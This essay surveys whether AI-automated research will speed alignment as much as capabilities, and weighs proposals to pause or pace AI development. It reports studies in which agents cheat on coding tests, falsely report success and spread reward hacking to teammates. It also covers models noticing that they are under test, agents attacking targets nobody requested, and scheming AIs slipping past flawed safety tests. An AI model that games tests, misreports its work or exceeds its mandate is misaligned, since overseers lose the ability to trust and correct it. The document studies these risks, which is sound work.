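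In robotics, extra agents did save calendar time when each had its own equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) paired every agent with a physical robot and let the agents copy one another's successful methods. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. Alignment researchers could run the same kind of test on any of the ten failures by measuring how long teams of 1, 5, 25 and 125 agents take to close half the gap.

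### How long each experiment takes

The agents were fast partly because their experiments were short. In August, each agent proposed an average of 32 methods in up to 48 hours, or about one every hour and a half. A person who tried one method every working day would need more than six weeks to try as many. The average team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run, after roughly eight attempts per agent.

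Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and that detecting them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. If each attempt took three days, eight in a row would take 24 days and 32 would take more than three months. A developer with enough agents and chips could make all 160 of a team's attempts at once and finish in three days, but the agents couldn't use the results of one attempt to improve another.

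How much time this would save depends on how much later attempts build on earlier ones. The test without a shared forum measured only what agents learn from each other, because each agent could still learn from its own results. Neither study included a team in which every attempt was independent, which would show how much of the research is serial.

Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run long experiments only on the most promising ones. They also want agents to get better at stopping bad experiments early and finding short tests that predict the results of long ones. If a three-day experiment could give a reliable answer after three hours, 32 attempts run one after another would take four days instead of 96. Developers would first have to check the short tests against some full experiments, which would still take three days each.

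## What could keep alignment slow after research is automated?

The agents in Anthropic's experiments worked quickly on problems where the results could be scored. But before switching on a much more capable AI, a developer has to judge whether it is safe, and no single test settles that. Agents might run every relevant experiment in a week, but somebody would still have to decide what the results mean.

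### Research that only looks right

Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at UK AISI (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated research could lead a developer to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the research aren't scheming.

One plan for automating alignment research resembles Leike's and Carlsmith's. People and AI agents work out how to align the next generation of AI, then write an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new generation isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys that generation, and it joins the research on its own successor. People hand over more of the work with each generation.

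Alignment could stay slow partly because of what Leike calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. People are good at judging some of them, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but repeatedly make the same mistakes on others. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

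Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research because researchers cannot safely test whether an AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to measure something else, such as how honest the AI is in tests or how a smaller, deliberately misaligned model behaves, and then judge how much they can infer about the AI they are worried about.

An agent that learns from people's approval learns to produce what they approve of, so where people judge badly, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals a test's purpose to the AI being tested. Later, agents may offer arguments that nobody can follow.

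Physicists were able to abandon the mistaken theory of the aether because they could keep testing their ideas. Alignment researchers may not get another try if they discover a mistake only after deploying a misaligned AI.

Current models already make some mistakes of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from earlier in 2026 in which models faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. People can catch most such errors fairly easily. Nobody has measured how often agents make the subtler errors the argument is about, or whether they make more of them than human researchers do.

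### Ten papers with the same flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when each paper behind it is sound on its own terms. The agents that write the papers share training, the reviewers share biases, and the papers may all rest on one assumption about how AI systems work, so that if it is false, all their conclusions fail.

Passing many safety tests is much weaker evidence of safety if the tests might share a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new AI is scheming, and gives it ten tests. A safe AI always passes, while a scheming AI has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent and the AI passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any schemer pass, then after ten passes the chance that the AI is scheming falls only to 9%.

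Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would leave it at 9%, but ten tests based on a different idea, which has a separate one-in-ten chance of being flawed, would bring it down to 1%.

So extra agents help only if they come up with a different idea. A large team can quickly write 10,000 more tests of the first kind, but if AI researchers think as much alike as Trammell fears, they may never think of a second kind.

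This delays only developers who are careful enough to ask whether the tests share a flaw and to wait for an answer. A careless developer would see the 0.1% and carry on, so a safe project could take longer than a reckless one even if both had unlimited AI labour.

### Human review as a serial step

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much text people would have to check. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens a second, they produce almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time can read roughly 100 million words a day, so the agents write about 10,000 times as much. Most models are slower than Lermen assumes, but even at 50 tokens a second the agents would write about 500 times as much as the people could read.

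A developer can hire more people to read the automated research, so no one person has to read all of it. Deciding how the findings fit together is harder to divide, because a flaw may lie in an assumption shared by two papers that different people read. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people also have to make this decision before the next generation of AI systems can start work.

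Suppose a developer goes through six generations of AI, and each takes two months of research followed by two months of human review, for a total of 24 months. If AI does the research ten times faster, the total falls to about 13 months. Even faster research can't bring it below 12, because the six human reviews still have to happen one after another.

The obvious way to save time is to review less carefully, and this may happen without anyone deciding to do it. Lermen points out that people who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds. Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to face pressure to approve large amounts of work quickly.

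They suggest a better way to save time. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers designed to keep as much of the information as possible. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would show how much information they had kept. If this cut each review to two weeks, the six generations would take about four months. It would also leave fewer overlapping pieces of evidence to combine. Nobody has shown that it works, and if the original research shares a flaw, the new papers might preserve it.

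### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents that share their work can also spread bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

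Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though nearly every cheat was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

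Some simple measures worked better. In one test, one planted cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Starting again with a new agent also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A developer could limit the spread of cheating by replacing agents often, but might lose some of what they had learned.

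The experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Cheating in the networks also didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. But something similar has happened in a research setting. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, false proofs spread through a group of Google DeepMind agents via their shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents objected but couldn't stop the spread.

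Agreement among agents tells a developer less when the agents influence each other. If ten agents work separately and each has a 7% chance of cheating, a majority will almost always be honest. But if nearly every agent that sees an accepted cheat goes along with it, ten matching results may be no stronger evidence than one. Agents in Anthropic's experiments seemed to gain from sharing findings, so a developer may have to choose between a faster team and one whose members can check each other independently.

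### When capabilities speed up more

Even if people could check alignment research perfectly, it might speed up less than capabilities research. Suppose each has ten years of work left at the old rate. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, the capabilities work will take one year and the alignment work 3.3 years. Someone would then have to delay the new AI by 2.3 years, until the alignment work is done.

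If C and A are the years of work left on capabilities and alignment, and c and a are their speed-up factors, the delay needed is

delay = A/a − C/c

With ten years left on each:

| Capabilities speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Capabilities finish after | Alignment finishes after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 5 years | 7.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 3 times | 1 year | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |
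| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| 100 times | 3 times | 5 weeks | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 times | 30 times | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | 12 weeks |

A small difference in speed-up at low speeds can cause as much delay as a large difference at high speeds. Once capabilities research is fast, the delay depends almost entirely on how much alignment research speeds up. Raising the capabilities speed-up from 10 to 100 adds less than a year to the delay, whereas raising the alignment speed-up from 3 to 6 removes almost 20 months.

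A threefold speed-up could also mean that AI does two-thirds of the alignment work instantly and can't help with the rest. The remaining third might be the fuzzy judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

### Scores for ten research areas

A forecast from early 2026 predicted which kinds of AI research would speed up tenfold first. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors. A high score means the factor makes the area easier to speed up.

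Two factors, feedback quality and whether an area is short of labour rather than computing power, each had a weight of 2.5. Reliance on routine work rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and task length had a weight of 1. Commercial incentives, the risk that scheming AIs would sabotage the work, and the amount of available data each had a weight of 0.5 or less.

The forecaster skimmed papers, read AI-written summaries of each area and estimated the scores. The final scores combined these estimates with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and gave the forecaster's more weight.

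| Area | Overall score | Feedback quality | Short of labour rather than computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **3.43** | **8.07** |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 3.62 | 7.62 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | 5.78 | 4.38 | 8.12 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 3.88 | 7.88 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | 3.88 | 6.75 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.38 | 10.00 |
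| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.50** | **4.45** |
| Agent scaffolding (software that helps a model act) | 7.35 | 7.50 | 6.62 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 7.09 | 9.12 | 5.25 |
| Making and selecting training data | 6.22 | 6.00 | 3.88 |
| Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | 6.21 | 7.38 | 4.38 |
| Better methods for the main training run | 5.37 | 7.50 | 2.12 |

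The forecaster concluded that most capabilities research would speed up tenfold before most safety research. This conclusion depends heavily on the feedback factor. Without it, and with the other weights unchanged, the averages are nearly equal, at 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capabilities. Anything that made alignment research easier to check could therefore remove most of the predicted gap.

Alignment theory has the lowest score, and even that may be too high. It needs hardly any computing power, so it got a perfect 10 on that factor, which accounts for nearly three-quarters of its total. Without that factor, it would score 1.6. Extra AI labour helps a theorist little if nobody can tell whether the AI is making progress.

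The scores predict only an order, not a size or a date, so they can't supply the numbers for the delay formula. The forecaster spent about a week on them and warned that the result was sensitive to uncertain weights. The model also leaves out how well each kind of work can be divided among researchers and how often it has to wait for people, both central to MIRI's argument.

One commenter thought the result depended on the risk of scheming, and argued that human-level AIs might well not scheme. The forecaster had already halved the weight on that factor because of this uncertainty, and replied that removing it wouldn't change the conclusion. The published scores support this, since the averages without scheming are 5.40 and 6.34.

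The same commenter made a better objection about the length of tasks. Once AI does well on week-long tasks, capabilities researchers will need longer and harder ones to see whether a new model is better, and will have to wait longer for feedback. Many safety researchers could still learn from tasks that take minutes or hours. If so, capabilities research may lose some of its advantage as AI improves. The commenter made exceptions for research that makes models cheaper to run without changing what they can do, and for the main training run, where researchers can quickly measure how well a model predicts text.

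Another commenter suggested that large amounts of mediocre work are more useful in some areas than in others. A thousand crude examples of an AI hiding a flaw in software can help AI control researchers, but the same number of mediocre ideas for training a model probably won't help anyone. This favours some safety research, though not alignment theory.

### How much faster is AI research now?

The best outside measurement covers capabilities at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes estimates by METR staff, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. They guessed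 that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

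By mid-August, the AI agents that OpenAI's researchers use were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But people still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code to run and serve models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave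 to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

Google DeepMind's reports are less clear. According to Decrypt, the company said in October that AI hadn't significantly sped up its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building better AI a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI has mostly made up for the research getting harder.

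None of these figures measures how much faster alignment research has become. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned in March that existing data might not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. OpenAI's count of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but the company attributes this partly to new hires and people changing jobs, which add labour rather than speed up research.

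Surveys about staffing offer a rough comparison. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, which suggests that the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The late-2025 poll of Anthropic's alignment managers suggests only 1.1 to 1.3 times. But the OpenAI survey came later, after AI had improved a great deal, so the difference may have nothing to do with alignment.

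Public measurements also tend to cover work that is easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability have clearly accelerated, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Alignment tests can also mislead. Lermen notes that a model can't fake being good at mathematics, but it can behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers who looked inside the model found signs of such awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned the test in only about 1%.

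### Failures that take time to appear

Some alignment experiments will be slow however quickly agents can think, because some failures appear only after a long time. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of a million, researchers need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but with enough chips they can run them all at the same time. If an agent misbehaves only after six months of work, the test takes six months even with a million copies running. Each attempted repair then needs another six-month test, so four rounds of testing take two years.

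Faster AI would help in some cases. An agent that works entirely on a computer might do six months of human work in less than two weeks if it were 15 times as fast as a person. But an agent that deals with customers, suppliers or laboratories has to work at their pace. Researchers can simulate these interactions, but they have to judge whether the simulation is realistic enough, and the agent may detect that it is in a simulation.

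This waiting doesn't necessarily favour capabilities, because developers who want an AI to run a business for a year also need to find out whether it can, and that may take a year. But they can release a product that works for a week and improve it later. A developer worried that the AI will cause a catastrophe in its sixth month can't safely release it to find out.

The most direct test of alignment would be to let an AI become powerful enough to take over and see whether it does, as the commenter on the forecast observed. Researchers can't run that test, however fast they work. They have always had to use indirect tests, many of which are short. Relying on these saves calendar time but again raises the question of how much an indirect test reveals.

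### MIRI's reply to AI-assisted alignment

MIRI's leaders think these problems are bad enough that developers shouldn't rely on AI to solve alignment. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous, so developers would need to trust it before they had the solution that would justify trusting it.

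Yudkowsky gave a more detailed reason in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He described a system with one part that suggests answers and another that verifies them. This works well if the verifier is reliable, but if it has flaws, a more powerful suggester may only get better at exploiting them. He thinks people are poor verifiers of alignment proposals, as the long disagreements between alignment researchers suggest.

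This argument is close to what Bowkis and colleagues say about agents that learn from human approval, although they want to improve the verifier and MIRI wants to halt AI development. The argument also explains why success in mathematics, where Lean can reliably check proofs, wouldn't convince MIRI.

MIRI does not deny that AI can help with narrower work, such as interpretability. But Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list of dangers that researchers could discover an AI's plan to kill everyone and still not know how to build a stronger AI without such a plan. Lermen makes a similar point about detecting misalignment. A warning can be very valuable if it persuades people to stop, because that gives researchers more time, but they still have to do the alignment work.

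Supporters of automation have a good answer to the claim that an AI able to do alignment research would already be too dangerous. In the kind of plan that Leike and Carlsmith defend, the first automated researcher only has to help align a slightly more capable successor, and it might do that while people can still supervise it.

This answer is weak because every step has to work. If each safety assessment has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 20 in a row are right is 67%. Larger steps would mean fewer assessments, but each AI would have to help align one much more capable than itself. A later generation might catch an earlier mistake, unless the mistake has already produced a misaligned AI that hides it.

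They can also at least partly answer Yudkowsky's point about the verifier by testing the verifier on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and data from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends. Researchers could then see whether the agents draw the conclusions that turned out to be right. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having non-experts judge work with AI help, while experts who know the answer check their judgments. Another team could hide errors in papers to see which errors reviewers miss.

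Different teams can start all of these tests now and run them in parallel. The tests could show that a checking method is poor before anyone depends on it. Good results would be harder to interpret, because an agent that judges finished projects well might still fail on a question that no person has answered. Deciding how far to trust it would be another fuzzy task.

The same paper is cautious about the best-known methods of scalable oversight. Debate, for example, narrows a disagreement until a person only has to judge one small point. This suits an argument in which each step follows from the last. But a safety assessment depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence that affect one another, and existing methods have no good way to combine them into an overall judgment. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the paper with three others, helped invent debate, so the criticism doesn't come from a dislike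 of the idea.

Another argument for automation is that alignment may gain more than capabilities from cheap labour. The forecast gave safety areas an average score of 8.07 for being limited by labour rather than computing power, and gave capabilities 4.45. The forecaster described a scenario in which AI solves key problems in alignment theory and interpretability in 2030, while capabilities research waits for more chips and speeds up only in 2032. The forecaster considered this less likely than the reverse, mainly because of feedback. The scenario would become considerably more plausible if the proposed tests led to much better ways of checking alignment work.

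OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, but says it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

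## How much calendar time would current proposals buy?

By December 2026, people had proposed holding back AI for between two weeks and several decades so that alignment research could catch up. In Soares's example, one piece of serial work takes 25 years. Researchers would need to work about 100 times as fast as people do to complete all of it during a 90-day delay, and 2.5 times as fast to complete it during a ten-year halt.

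### Waiting to use a new model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait is meant to prevent AIs from building their own successors, one after another, without anyone understanding the process.

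A 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they are four-fifths as productive with the old model as they would be with the new one. Each wait then delays progress by 18 days, and six waits delay it by about three and a half months.

Lifland and his colleagues modelled the proposal in more detail, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Their median estimate is that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are very uncertain. In the same model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days, though they think this estimate is slightly too low.

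Anthropic has promised to start with a 14-day wait, as an experiment. If it kept to 14-day waits throughout, Lifland would expect delays of about two weeks and four weeks to the same two milestones. The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticizes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Assuming six more generations before Anthropic loses control, and no progress at all during the waits, he calculates a total delay of only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

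The wait may help alignment more than these totals suggest. Anthropic's promise covers only capabilities research, so alignment researchers can use the new model immediately. If Finnveden's guess of 15 months of thought per calendar month is right, they could fit seven months of serial work into 14 days and almost four years into 90. But they would be relying on a newly trained model before anyone had much time to find out whether to trust it.

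### Proposals without a fixed length

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to slow AI development, not for an immediate delay.

The US government can already interrupt a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These interruptions kept finished models from customers but didn't necessarily slow work on the next ones.

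In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. This could cause no delay if the safeguards were ready, or many years of delay if they depended on theory that took that long to develop. Tying the delay to the safeguards makes sense when nobody knows how long alignment will take, but somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could check without deciding whether a model is safe.

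The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress hasn't passed it, and an American law wouldn't by itself stop developers in China.

### From a company's lead to an international halt

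The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* compares five plans and recommends Plan A. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, companies make their AI research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the scenario's announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). AI reaches the level of top human experts about halfway through the ten extra years. If people have finished five years of a 25-year piece of work by then, AI researchers need to be only four times as fast as people to finish the other 20 years of work in the remaining five or so.

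Plan S begins with a halt, which in the AI Futures Project's preferred version lasts at least three to five years. Development then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A. MIRI's halt would last until someone had solved alignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by MIRI researchers, compares four courses for the world and finds all of them unacceptably risky except building an "off switch" for AI development and then halting it.

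The other plans are for a world without a deal. Under Plan B, the United States goes as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Under Plan C, a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and spends most of it on safety. Under Plan D, the leading company keeps training more capable systems, and its safety team can't stop it.

The table shows how fast researchers would have to work to fit a 25-year piece of work into each delay.

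| Proposal | Delay | Speed-up needed | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks | Over 300 times | Practising a slowdown |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 60 to 86 times | Keeping people in control of AI research |
| Plan C | 1 to 12 months | 25 to 300 times | Alignment research by AI |
| Plan S | At least 3 to 5 years | At most 5 to 8 times | Research before more capable AI exists |
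| Plan A | 10 years | 2.5 times | Alignment research by people, then mostly by AI |
| MIRI's halt | Until someone solves alignment | None | Raising human intelligence, then alignment |

The longest delays depend least on AI and most on governments. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. Overall, he expects that people won't solve it in time.

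### How much delay is likely?

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, Christiano expected people's concern to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario in which AI seemed likely to end in disaster. He thought political and institutional obstacles would make a longer delay hard. Researchers would have to work 50 to 100 times as fast as people to fit the 25-year piece into the shorter delay, and 12.5 to 25 times as fast to fit it into the longer one.

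Christiano also expected 5–50% of AI investment to go to alignment. Alfour expected 1–5%, but his main worry was that funders can't tell which research is useful, so neither money nor time would reliably turn into progress. He argued that people are bad at breaking abstract concepts into smaller parts, agreeing about them, and getting feedback while working on them. Christiano replied that researchers can try most plausible approaches on models that aren't yet dangerous. For example, if a method depends on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of today's models. Alfour expected many such methods to stop working once AI could take notes, use tools and interact with the world.

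They also disagreed about warnings. Christiano expected alarming evidence that would persuade the leading companies to slow down, while Alfour thought a capable AI would wait to misbehave until it could succeed. So far there have been warnings, but the response has been modest. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei changed his mind partly because OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei's company has still committed to only 14 days per model.

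### How soon is the deadline?

A delay adds to the time that would remain without it, and forecasters disagree by more than a decade about how long that is. In November 2026, every contributor to an AI Futures Project forecast thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until then, even the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best AI researchers before 2029.

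The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate the same month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are about slightly different events, but the gap is large enough to matter more than most of the proposals:

| AI arrives | Speed-up needed with no delay | With two more months | With ten more years |
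|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 23 times | 20 times | 2.3 times |
| Start of 2040 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |

If Erdil is right, researchers already have more time than Plan A would add to the earlier forecast, and doubling their speed would let them finish one piece of work that would otherwise take 25 years. A two-month delay would hardly help if the AI Futures Project is right. Anyone unsure which forecast is right has good reason to prepare now for a long halt, because nobody could negotiate one in the last few months of 2027.

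### Is it better to wait now or later?

Amodei thinks the pause many people called for in 2023 would have been premature. Models were so limited, he writes, that using them to study alignment risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues that if nobody can arrange a global pause, the safest companies should use their lead at the last possible moment. His reason is similar to the one Carlsmith gave for saving a short pause until the "sweet spot".

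According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen would normally have a company with a short lead pause once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The company would then use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy and improve its safety work, and save the rest for the AI to align its successor.

They would stop earlier if methods for controlling untrusted AI might fail before it reaches that level, or if the lead is long enough for two pauses. Stopping early may also use up almost none of the lead if a rival makes progress mainly by stealing the leader's models and algorithms, since the rival slows down too. They write that even if a company follows the plan and pauses late, a misaligned AI taking over is "arguably the most likely outcome".

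The value of a late pause also depends on whether the company stops. On Finnveden's numbers, a month's delay at the end is worth 15 months' delay now. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company will stop, the later month is still worth three months' delay now on average. The earlier month is worth more only if the chance is below about 7%. But this applies only to research that AI can speed up 15-fold. If AI can't help with the concepts that Soares worries about, a month's delay is equally useful whenever it comes, so an early month is better because it is more certain.

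Early delay can help diplomacy as well as research. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal and partly to have time to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

The same question divides supporters of Plans A and S. An *AI 2040* co-author puts the chance of an international deal collapsing or losing much of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%. The co-author argues that if the deal fails after three years, Plan A will at least have produced better AI and some useful research from it, while Plan S will have produced less. A critic replied that current AI is good at things that aren't holding alignment research back, so making it more capable adds danger without saving much time. The critic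 also thought "no new AI" was an easier rule to keep than a series of difficult judgments about how much progress is safe.

### Using a halt to raise human intelligence

MIRI's leaders would use a long halt to make some researchers more intelligent before they try to solve alignment. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Scientists have to develop the method, use it to produce more intelligent people, and then wait for those people to do the research. AI could speed up the first step, but the last would still go at the speed of human thought. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he writes only for himself.)

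Suppose the method takes five years to develop and works only on embryos, who need 20 years to grow up. Even if they then do 25 years of work in half the time, they finish after 37.5 years, 12.5 years later than ordinary researchers who started immediately. This kind of enhancement therefore saves time only if ordinary researchers would take much longer than 25 years or never succeed, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A method that worked on adults would be much quicker, but Greenblatt and Larsen consider it even more speculative than copying a brain.

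Whole brain emulation means reproducing a person's mind on a computer, where it could run faster than a biological one. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would be possible three to five years after fairly powerful AI becomes available, if governments and companies make an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars. If development took four years, emulations running at ten times human speed could then do 25 years of thinking in two and a half years, for a total of six and a half. That would fit into Plan A's ten years but not into a company's lead of a few months, and the roadmap calls the idea "almost hopeless" under Plan C.

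Carlsmith thinks that emulation is still far away and that making automated alignment researchers safe is a better bet. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so the field has plenty of room to expand. He also warns that more intelligent people might seek power for themselves, and that giving them a lot of power would raise some of the same worries as AI does.

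### Would alignment research stall without newer models?

Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that a halt could leave researchers studying the wrong thing. This objection was strong in 2023 but is weaker now, because models can deceive people, attack computer systems and carry out long tasks, and researchers can study these behaviors directly. Some failures may still appear only in more capable models, so more time with current models would not reveal them.

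Greenblatt and Larsen think a company that had paused probably couldn't get more done with an even more capable model, because people would already be struggling to understand the research well enough to check it. But they would support going further if researchers ran out of things to learn from the existing model and could safely control a better one.

A halt could also proceed in stages, which Carlsmith prefers to stopping every new model until alignment is completely solved. Developers would meet a safety standard, build a slightly more capable AI, study it, and then have to meet the next standard. This would give researchers newer models to work with, but it would also add the repeated human reviews that could keep alignment work slow after automation.

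### Rivals and stockpiled chips

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies' reluctance to slow down alone as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the race between countries may be less bleak. In his example, a country believes there is a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, it makes sense for the country to race too. But if the rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so going slowly can be in the country's own interest even without a way to punish cheating. This reasoning holds only if both governments take the risk seriously.

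A country could also cheat by improving its algorithms, which are much harder to monitor than data centres. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped completely in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers use a lot of computing power for experiments, but automated research could speed it up.

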